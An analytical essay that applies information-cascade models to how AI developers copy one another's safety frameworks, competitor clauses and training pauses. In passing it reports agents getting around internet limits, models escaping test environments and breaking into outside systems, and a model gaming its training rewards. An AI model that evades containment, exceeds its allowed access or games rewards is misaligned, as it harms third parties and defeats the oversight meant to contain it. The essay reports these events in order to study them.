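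Both methods need people to have some idea of what others believe, and the guarantee of honesty assumes a large group whose members interpret evidence in the same way. People could also agree in advance on a false answer. Above all, someone must have the relevant evidence. The doctors in the example have it because their results depend on whether the treatment works. If their patients would have done equally well either way, their answers would contain no information about the treatment. The methods also fail if people have already copied one another and report the crowd's opinion as their own.

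### Paying people to defy the crowd

If people reveal what they know only by acting, a planner can reward them for taking the less popular action. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, determined how much such rewards can achieve. Their planner sees all past choices but nobody's private signal, and doesn't know the right answer. The planner decides what to tell each new person about past choices and can pay that person to choose a particular option.

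Suppose the farmers with unbounded readings between 0 and 1 have seen earlier choices that make the new seed 90 per cent likely to be better. Without a payment, a farmer rejects it only if their reading is below 0.1, which happens 1 per cent of the time if the seed is better and 19 per cent if it is worse. If the planner offers anyone who rejects the seed half of what a correct choice is worth, farmers reject it on any reading below 0.25. That happens 6 per cent of the time if the seed is better and 44 per cent if it is worse, so when earlier farmers have wrongly chosen the new seed, someone rejects it much sooner.

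A subsidy affects what others infer even when a farmer turns it down. If a farmer adopts the seed despite the subsidy, others take this as stronger evidence for the seed, and the odds in its favor rise from 9 to 15 instead of 11. The planner then has to offer a larger subsidy to keep the next farmer responsive to a contrary signal.

Brandl and colleagues call learning efficient if the expected total number of wrong choices in an endless line of people is finite. This is stricter than requiring the crowd to settle on the right choice eventually. With the readings above, the crowd is certain to do that, but the expected number of mistakes along the way is infinite.

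Their theorem covers unbounded signals for which the chance of a reading below q shrinks in proportion to q^α as q approaches zero. The larger α is, the rarer very strong signals are. Without intervention, learning is efficient if α is less than 1 and inefficient otherwise. In the farmers' case, α is 1. Brandl and colleagues proved that when α is 1 or more, no combination of disclosure and payments makes learning efficient on a finite budget. The planner would have to keep making offers arbitrarily close to the full value of a correct choice.

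Disclosure fails because more precise information about past choices helps people avoid mistakes but makes them rely less on their own signals, so their choices reveal less. A planner who could dictate how people respond to their signals could make learning efficient. The obstacle is therefore that people choose what is best for themselves.

The budget in the theorem counts the money the planner offers, whether or not anyone collects it. In a second theorem, Brandl and colleagues show that a planner who can make unlimited offers can achieve efficiency while paying out as little as they like. The planner subsidises only the unpopular option, and only when the crowd is very confident, so few people have strong enough evidence to claim the money. A body with a fixed fund couldn't honestly promise these payments, but a very wealthy one might rarely have to make them.

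The impossibility result rules out efficiency, but a disclosure policy can still reduce mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a few people receive proof of the truth and everyone else has a signal that is right two times in three. Hiding the first person's choice from the second cuts the chance of an initial wrong herd from about 33 to 26 per cent. Nobody yet knows which disclosure policy leads to the fewest mistakes in general, or whether it is always possible to do better than showing everyone all earlier choices.

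Brandl and colleagues expect their result to extend to signals with even rarer extremes, but have not proved it. The payments in their model depend only on what the planner has disclosed and on the person's own choice. Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021) showed that payments that also depend on what the next person does can lead people to the choices best for the whole line. Brandl and colleagues' theorem also does not cover paying people directly for reporting their signals, as scoring rules and the truth serum are meant to do.

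### What independence costs

People who work independently often duplicate each other's work. If each reviewer's signal is right 70 per cent of the time, going from one reviewer to three cuts the chance of a wrong majority from 30 to 21.6 per cent. Going from 11 to 13 cuts it only from 7.8 to 6.2 per cent, for the same added cost. If all the reviewers read the same trial report, the gain is smaller still, and the money would be better spent on another trial.

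Waiting for more opinions also delays the decision. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one nothing, adding two reviewers to a panel of 11 raises the decision's expected value by less than 2 per cent. If the delay lowers that value by more than the reviewers add, it is better to decide without them, however independent their advice is. Delphi rounds add to the delay because every expert has to answer before the next round can begin.

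People may also misstate their estimates to influence the result. If ten reviewers put a drug's chance of working at 60 per cent and an eleventh, who wants it approved, claims 100 per cent, the average rises to almost 64 per cent. The median stays at 60, but it would also stay there if the eleventh reviewer really had proof that the drug works. This is another reason to collect the evidence behind each estimate.

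Even when committee members vote at the same time, they may not vote according to their own information. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* considers members, such as those on FDA committees, who want the committee to be right but also care about having voted the right way themselves. In a large committee, a single vote is unlikely to decide the outcome, so members may vote mainly to protect their own record. If 13 members vote independently and each is right 80 per cent of the time, the other 12 split evenly, leaving one member's vote to decide the outcome, in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. A member who fears being blamed for approving a dangerous drug can therefore vote no with almost no risk of blocking a good one, but if enough members do this, the committee will reject the good drug.

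## What do AI developers see of one another, and do they copy it?

The companies that build the most capable AI models each decide what tests and safeguards are enough, and they watch one another while they decide. The FDA hides its committee members' votes until all of them have voted, but nobody hides the companies' early decisions in this way.

### What a rival can see

A developer can read its rivals' safety frameworks and test reports, try their products and see when those products are released. But most of the evidence behind a rival's decision stays inside the company.

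| | What a rival can see | What it mostly cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Release dates and how the product behaves | Models that only staff use or that the company has held back |
| Tests | Published summaries | Full results, including inconclusive ones |
| Safeguards | The written framework and the product's refusals | Monitoring and limits on internal use |
| Failures | Incidents that affect outsiders | Near misses |
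| Doubts | Resignations and public warnings | Objections that staff raise in private |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, illustrates how much a developer can keep private. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It can omit details for legal, commercial or safety reasons if it says so. At least 200 employees receive the complete report. Staff criticism of a draft goes to the board, but the company doesn't promise to publish it. If an employee reports a breach of the policy that turns out to involve a serious safety risk, Anthropic must tell its board but can choose whether to tell the public. A rival can therefore read the conclusion and much of the argument without learning who disagreed or what nearly went wrong.

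AI developers can also see one another's releases more easily than their decisions not to release a model, which outsiders learn about only if someone announces or leaks them. In the village, by contrast, a farmer who rejected the new seed was as visible as one who adopted it.

Failures become public mainly when they affect outsiders. According to *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting, in one OpenAI incident an AI agent training on a search task got around the limits on its internet access and used public chatbot services, which exposed users' images.

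In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models and published the results. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research organisation GovAI, mentions the exercise as something that could help developers compare models. But the models were already on the market, so the results came too late to influence the decision to release them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have also agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Because they share it privately, an outsider who sees two members make the same choice cannot tell whether they pooled their evidence first.

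### How safety frameworks spread

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed later that year and Google DeepMind in 2024. METR had counted twelve by December 2025 and compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). GovAI counts thirteen, including one from Shanghai AI Lab.

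| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on models in use | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A plan for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that trigger stricter measures | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
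| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The companies agree more on having oversight than on when to stop. They also differ in which dangers they cover. Eleven of the twelve list biological or chemical weapons, but only six list AI that automates AI research, and only two list large-scale manipulation. Cohere's framework focuses on more ordinary harms, such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. xAI and Magic rely on numerical test scores much more than the others do.

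In a post about revising its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the original version had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months. It added that some companies had introduced filters like its own against bioweapons requests. The order of events fits this account, but Anthropic is judging its own influence, and all three companies could have taken the idea of such frameworks from METR.

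Later adopters had other reasons to publish. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to produce frameworks, and four more have joined since. The frameworks were due by a summit in Paris in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month. California has since required large developers to have such a document, and the European Union's code of practice for AI asks for similar commitments.

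It is therefore plausible that other developers influenced the first two followers, but a joint promise and then the law explain much of the later spread. The twelve similar documents can't be counted as independent findings that this kind of framework works, because most of the companies were carrying out the same agreement.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Developers often assess a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a baseline such as a world without AI or one with only the models of 2023. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks explicitly or implicitly used competitors' models as a baseline. A competitor clause is a provision that makes a developer's safeguards depend on what other developers do.

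| Company | Date | What the framework allows or considers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Weaker safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Adopting its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta | February 2025 | Whether its model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | What its model adds to existing tools, including models anyone can download |
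| Amazon | February 2025 | What its model adds to public research and existing tools |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Adjusted safeguards if another developer's highly capable model lacks comparable ones |

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was close to causing a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such clause.

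The timing of the six provisions doesn't show that any company took its clause from another. The provisions are similar and all appeared within about six months, which is consistent with copying, but four of them coincided with the Paris deadline and every company faced the same commercial pressure. The wording also varies a great deal.

OpenAI's version lets it relax its safeguards only if another developer has a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, acknowledge the change publicly and share information to support its judgment. If every developer followed this rule, none would end up with weaker safeguards than the least careful developer, but the others could all weaken theirs to just above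 that level.

OpenAI was still using the thresholds from this framework in August 2026. On 18 November it published a new framework covering the whole life of a model, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), so the conditions of April 2025 may have changed.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind narrowed its clause by deleting the sentence that made its protocols depend on other organisations. The new version still lets it adjust security for a model whose abilities don't differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. That is a smaller concession, because it concerns protection against theft, and a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is easier to get.

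### How well can a developer judge a rival?

To use a competitor clause properly, a developer must establish that a rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk. If it gets each judgment right 80 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right only 51 per cent of the time.

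Companies have trouble judging the abilities of even their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not yet tell whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company judging another company's model often has to rely on public test results, which may be incomplete, exaggerated or impossible to compare with its own.

Safeguards are at least as hard to judge. Companies keep some of them secret so that attackers and competitors can't study them, and a model's answers don't reveal every precaution behind them. Two developers may also use different methods that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work. Overrating a rival's model and underrating its safeguards both push a developer towards weaker protection.

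Even if a developer is right that a competitor's safeguards are weaker, that may not justify relaxing its own. Some harms, such as those from dangerous health advice, grow with the number of users. Suppose weaker safeguards seriously harm one user in 100,000. A company with such safeguards and 10 million users would harm 100 people. If a competitor with 100 million users relaxed its safeguards to match, it would harm another 1,000. People may also combine two models to do things that neither could do alone.

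Small concessions can also add up. If each new release raises the risk by 5 per cent over the last, ten releases raise it by 63 per cent, although nobody ever accepted a large increase. The Frontier Model Forum has warned of such "risk creep". Standards could also fall suddenly if one company's lapse allowed several others to relax at once. These are arguments about what the clauses permit, not evidence that any company has used one.

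### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, is much more explicit about its dependence on other developers. Anthropic says the previous policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what others did, although a clause from October 2024 already allowed an exception. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

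Anthropic's plans for itself can differ considerably from its recommendations for the industry. For AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, it plans protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more uses. It recommends that the industry meet a higher standard, under which even a well-funded group would be unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the model.

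The policy's main argument is that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. In its post about the change, Anthropic also said its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had also acted slowly, and one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

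An appendix sets out how Anthropic will respond to competitors. It covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace the company's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
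| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The third commitment applies to Anthropic's models generally. Like the second, it is a promise to copy good practice, whereas the 2024 clause allowed the company to copy bad practice. But both promises depend on evidence about rivals, and Anthropic expects often to lack the information to tell whether a situation applies. The appendix also makes no firm promise for the case that prompted the rewrite, in which a close competitor has weak safeguards. In April 2026, version 3.1 clarified that the company might pause in other situations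 too, and the policy now says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to competitors, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards and how the comparison affected its decision. When the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. These rules would leave a record if Anthropic followed a rival towards weaker safeguards. Later versions of the rules let the Trust request outside reviews but reduced access to complete risk reports, which had previously gone to all staff with regular clearance.

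Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it takes rivals into account. But the careless competitor in its argument is hypothetical, so the policy isn't evidence that Anthropic has copied a particular rival's weaker practice.

In July 2026 an outside review found that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). This doesn't show that they copied one another, because companies under the same pressure to release products could each weaken their promises without looking at anyone else's.

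### Moving towards caution

During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also moved in the other direction, and here there is clearer evidence that one followed the other.

OpenAI slowed down first. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the highest danger level for hacking in its framework. Both reasons were OpenAI's own, so imitation isn't needed to explain the pause.

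*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in early September that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Former researchers had been issuing public warnings, and some employees had resigned. Around the same time, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that progress should slow to give work on preventing risks time to catch up. Anthropic also gave outside evaluators permanent access to the company, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

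*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 12 September that Altman then said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. This is the clearest case of copying, because Altman named the commitment he was matching. It shows that Anthropic influenced OpenAI, though a cascade would also require OpenAI to have set aside its own evidence. The two companies had already been considering similar ideas, and Altman had raised the idea of a joint pause with staff before that report.

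On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that it wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It will also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei wants the law to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone.

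Hours later OpenAI released *People must remain in control of the future*, in which it argued for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. The company proposed requiring developers to prove their safeguards are adequate each time their models cross a new capability threshold. It also wanted common standards, so that companies would not fall behind for being more careful.

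The timing suggests a response to Anthropic, though InfoQ notes that OpenAI's post also appeared on ChatGPT's fourth anniversary. OpenAI had already been working on some of this, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a shared measure of capability on 22 November. Amodei also called for legislation, while OpenAI did not mention a role for government, according to 凤凰网. The two announcements had similar aims, and their release may have been coordinated or hurried, but they don't show that OpenAI copied the contents.

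OpenAI and Anthropic may have influenced each other. A footnote in Anthropic's essay acknowledged that OpenAI began assessing the risks of its internal training and use of models in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI's pause came months before Anthropic's delay. But both companies had seen the same alarming incidents that summer, which could have led each to slow down independently.

Pachocki's measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of ten means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words. A common measure would help developers judge one another's models, but Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and misses improvements from letting models reason before they answer. OpenAI's published figures came from its own private code, so outsiders couldn't check them.

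Anthropic wants rivals to copy its precautions. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). As one way to encourage it, he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

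This is direct testimony about copying, but it comes from the person who would most like it to be true. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how much it matters to recruits. Even if the praise is honest, a rival learns only that the practice attracts staff, not whether it makes AI safer. The recruits may know no more about its effect on safety than the company they turned down.

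## Could copying lock in a false belief that an AI practice is safe?

Suppose AI developers decide one after another whether to adopt a practice, such as releasing a powerful model with a particular set of safeguards. The argument that they could all settle on an unsafe practice has four premises:

1. Each developer has private evidence about whether the practice is safe.
2. Its rivals see what it decides, but little of the evidence behind the decision.
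3. They take a decision to go ahead as a sign that the practice is safe.
4. Harm is rare or slow to appear, so results don't quickly correct a mistake.

If all four hold, a few early releases can settle the matter for the whole industry.

### How well the premises hold

Developers have private evidence about their own practices. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training on one model after noticing that the model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks. In April the company stopped making changes to its training tasks for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. Anthropic described both episodes at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Until a developer publishes something like this, its rivals have to judge its practices from the models it releases.

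Developers publish long safety reports, so others can see some of their reasoning too. But according to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, GovAI researcher Alan Chan doubts that the tests in these reports reflect how companies actually use their models, and says that models inside the companies often run without safeguards. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that developers may also avoid telling one another about incidents and near misses because they fear breaking competition law, even if that fear is mistaken.

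The third premise is the weakest. There is little public sign that any developer treats a rival's release as evidence of safety. Competitor clauses rest instead on the argument that one company's safeguards make little difference if a rival already offers an equally dangerous model without them. A company could accept that argument even if it thought the practice was dangerous. Developers may still privately infer from a rival's release that a practice is safe, and one with few safety staff has the most reason to.

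Some kinds of harm are rarer or slower to appear than others. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Failures of some kind are therefore common, although an investigation doesn't show that anyone was harmed. The catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent, such as an attack with a biological weapon, would be much rarer, so a short record without one is weak evidence of safety.

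### A line of developers

A small model with illustrative numbers shows what would follow if the premises were true. Suppose everyone starts out 80 per cent sure that a practice is safe, or odds of 4 to 1. Each developer has a private signal that is right 80 per cent of the time, so a favourable signal multiplies the odds by 4 and an unfavourable one divides them by 4. Developers decide in turn, see all earlier decisions and follow their own signal if they are undecided.

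| Favourable signals minus unfavourable ones | Chance that the practice is safe |
|---|---|
| −3 | 5.9% |
| −2 | 20% |
| −1 | 50% |
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 94.1% |
| 2 | 98.5% |

Suppose first that a developer deploys only when it is at least 90 per cent sure. The first developer deploys only if its signal is favourable. If the first holds back, the second can't be more than 80 per cent sure even with a favourable signal, so neither it nor any later developer deploys.

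If the first developer deploys, the second still uses its own signal. If that signal is favourable, the second developer is 98.5 per cent sure the practice is safe, and it deploys. Every later developer then deploys too, because even one with an unfavourable signal is still 94.1 per cent sure. If the second developer's signal is unfavourable, it holds back, and the third developer starts from the same position as the first.

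When the practice is actually unsafe, a signal is favourable only 20 per cent of the time. Let x be the chance that everyone ends up adopting it. Either the first two signals are both favourable (0.2 × 0.2), or a favourable one and an unfavourable one bring the line back to the start (0.2 × 0.8):

x = 0.04 + 0.16x = 3/63, or about 4.8 per cent

By the same reasoning, developers have a 76.2 per cent chance of adopting a safe practice and a 23.8 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it.

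A bar of 90 per cent makes sense if an unsafe deployment costs nine times as much as a safe one gains. A developer that bears only a ninth of that cost will deploy whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure. One deployment is then enough to start a cascade, because the next developer is still 80 per cent sure after an unfavourable signal of its own. If the first developer holds back, the odds are even, and the rest of the line behaves like the village, which goes wrong 5.9 per cent of the time with signals of this quality. For an unsafe practice,

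P(everyone adopts it) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.059 = 63/255, or about 24.7 per cent

Developers wrongly reject a safe practice only if the first developer holds back and the later ones then settle on the wrong choice, which happens 1.2 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.059). Shifting most of the harm onto other people makes an unsafe practice about five times as likely to spread through the industry.

The cautious 90 per cent bar works well against unsafe practices largely because one early refusal can stop everyone, but rivals have to see the refusal. Suppose they see only deployments and assume that a developer that hasn't deployed the practice hasn't considered it. Among five developers facing an unsafe practice, two favourable signals are then enough to start a cascade under the 90 per cent bar, and the chance of getting at least two is 26 per cent. Under the 50 per cent bar, one signal is enough,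 and the chance of getting at least one is 67 per cent. A careful rival would allow for hidden refusals, but it would need to know roughly how many others had considered the practice.

### When everyone relies on the same test

The developers in this model each have separate evidence. If they all relied instead on one test that is right 80 per cent of the time, they would adopt an unsafe practice 20 per cent of the time under either bar. Five developers who each ran a separate test and pooled the results before anyone decided would be wrong 5.8 per cent of the time.

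| | Unsafe practice adopted, 90% bar | Safe practice rejected, 90% bar | Unsafe practice adopted, 50% bar | Safe practice rejected, 50% bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding in turn | 4.8% | 23.8% | 24.7% | 1.2% |
| All using one test | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Five pooling separate tests | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

A shared test also makes agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. If five developers deploy because of the same favourable result, the true odds that the practice is safe are 16 to 1. An onlooker who thought each developer had run a separate test would put the odds at 4,096 to 1.

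Something similar happened in 2026 in tests of how well AI models can hack. In these tests, developers ask a model to break into a machine on a closed network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They remove the model's usual safeguards to see what it could do without them, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls standard for such tests. This is safe only if the network really is closed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a setup mistake at Irregular, an outside company that ran some of these tests, left the machines connected to the internet. Anthropic's models, which had been told they had no internet access, broke into the real systems of three organisations.

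*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached systems during its tests, and that Irregular says it was all one issue. The four companies disclosed it separately, with Google last. An outsider who had counted the companies as four independent endorsements of this way of testing would have been badly misled.

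That doesn't make it a cascade, because each company had its own good reason to remove the safeguards and to want an outside tester. They may have chosen the same tester because rivals trusted it, or because few companies do this kind of testing.

The harm was also hard to see. Anthropic found the three incidents in six test runs out of 141,006. Someone reading the records of 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing one of the six, and the company had generally reviewed only a sample. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which was found only in August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

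### Practices that stop being safe

Developers can also end up with a false belief that was true when they formed it. Anthropic began its hacking tests in February 2025 with a much weaker model, which could do less damage if something went wrong. By 2026 it had concluded that a test with only fictional targets could still be dangerous, because the model itself had become a threat.

Some of the evidence in a long record of safe use comes from older, weaker models. If a practice has a 10 per cent chance of becoming unsafe with each new generation of models, there is a 41 per cent chance that it has become unsafe after five generations. A newcomer that copies the industry's practice may be relying on evidence that was correct several generations ago.

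### Reasons to doubt that the industry would get stuck

Published reports weaken the argument because rivals can judge the reasons for a decision as well as the decision. If every developer published its signal honestly, the line of developers would do as well as developers who pool their tests. Even a vague report can help, since it may show that a company tested very little. But reports that leave out unfavourable results can make matters worse, as with the selective citations that Greenberg traced in medicine.

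Developers also disagree in public, which they wouldn't do if they were all in the same cascade. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work over safety concerns, a few days after Anthropic said its safeguards made it unnecessary to pause work on its most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that this reversed their usual roles. Neither company simply adopted the other's position, and Anthropic supported its own with a 186-page report.

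The two companies acted more alike than it seemed. At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier training tasks on unreleased models for several weeks. A rival watching in mid-August could have taken Anthropic's public position as evidence that no such pause was needed. The companies disagreed about how fast to go, but Axios noted that neither was stopping. Companies that openly disagree about pace can still share a mistaken belief that neither of them questions.

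The model also assumes that each developer chooses only once. Real developers choose again with every new AI system and can drop a practice that looks worse than it did before. This gives them more chances to correct an error, provided they look for new evidence each time instead of repeating their last decision.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

A cascade is fragile, so public evidence of failure should make developers use their own judgment again. In the model with the 90 per cent bar, one unfavourable public test, as reliable as a private one, lowers the social belief from 98.5 to 94.1 per cent. A developer whose own signal is also unfavourable is then only 80 per cent sure the practice is safe, and holds back.

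On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a closed test environment and had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Anthropic says this disclosure prompted it to search its own records. It began the search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and found the three incidents at Irregular the next day. This is good evidence that one company's public failure can expose hidden failures at another.

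Both companies then changed what they did. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It now asks outside testers to:

- keep these tests off the internet by default, and check this before each one;
- tell the model explicitly what it may and may not touch;
- check that the task can be solved, since a model facing an impossible task tends to look for a way around it;
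- watch the model as it works, and stop it if it strays.

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then gradually restored this work. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI estimates that its wider monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. By late August, AI companies and security firms were reconsidering how to test advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026).

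OpenAI paused partly because of the break-in and partly because it was worried about Astra, and its safety framework already committed it to pausing over such a worry. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But the immediate limits on running code were clearly a response to the break-in.

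The changes don't show that a cascade had existed, because a break-in at another company is strong evidence and would have alarmed even a developer that had never copied anyone. The first round of changes also wasn't enough. Gioino notes that in late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

### When the warning comes too late

A cascade's fragility protects people only if a warning arrives before serious harm. Suppose that each month an unsafe practice has a 9 per cent chance of causing a visible near miss and a 1 per cent chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The near miss comes first about 90 per cent of the time. If companies disclose only a third of their near misses, the industry gets a public warning before a disaster about 75 per cent of the time.

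The break-in at Hugging Face was a warning of this kind, since the companies could still close off their test environments afterwards. Some decisions can't be reversed. If a developer lets anyone download a model and later finds that it is dangerous, it can stop offering the model but can't take back the copies. Those copies would still be in circulation even if every other developer learned from the mistake and changed course at once.

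A wrong cascade about a reversible practice may waste little more than the time it takes to notice the problem, but developers need the separate evidence before they first deploy an irreversible one. A higher bar also helps, but under the model's 90 per cent bar, developers reject nearly a quarter of safe practices, some of which might have protected people. If nobody uses a practice, it also produces no results that could show that rejecting it was a mistake.

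### Common practice in law

Laws can make a copied practice harder to abandon. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's, and that these frameworks then became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how their frameworks take account of official standards and of what the industry agrees is best practice. If companies agree because they copied one another, the law may treat one company's judgment as an industry consensus.

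However, SB 53 lets each company choose most of its own safeguards, so it mainly locks in the practice of publishing a framework. It also requires regular reports on catastrophic risk, which can give the state evidence that it couldn't get from companies' decisions alone.

Williams and colleagues think the European Union's code of practice allows a developer to compare its protection against theft with that of models anyone can download. They find it less clear whether a developer may also compare its other safeguards with a competitor's. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be no more dangerous overall than existing ones. This works for railways because accident records show how dangerous the existing ones are. But if the whole AI industry had adopted an unsafe practice whose harm hadn't yet appeared, a newcomer could meet the same standard by copying it.

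Changing a law also takes longer than changing a company's policy. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests in a day. If a law had required such tests, the company might have needed a regulator's permission to stop. But a rule that is hard to change can keep companies from abandoning a good practice under commercial pressure.

### Cascade, race or reputation?

Developers may follow one another into a practice that none of them believes is safe. Suppose a developer gains 1 from a safe deployment and loses 9 from an unsafe one, so it wants to be 90 per cent sure, but it is only 80 per cent sure. Then a rival deploys. This could change its decision in several ways:

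- **Cascade:** it infers that the rival had a favourable signal, and its own estimate rises to 94 per cent.
- **Race:** its estimate stays at 80 per cent, but waiting would now lose it customers worth 4. It does better to deploy if it is at least 50 per cent sure.
- **Reputation:** its estimate stays at 80 per cent, but failing alongside the rival would cost it only 1 instead of 9, because the two would share the blame. Its bar again falls to 50 per cent.

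The developer deploys in each case, so the deployment alone doesn't show why.

A race can produce this pattern even when no firm has private evidence. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can each deploy an AI system now or test it for another period. Either system may be unsafe, the firms pay for only part of any harm, and whichever deploys first gets a larger share of the market. Both may deploy earlier than would be best for their combined profits. In some cases each firm would wait if the other did, but both deploy for fear of missing out.

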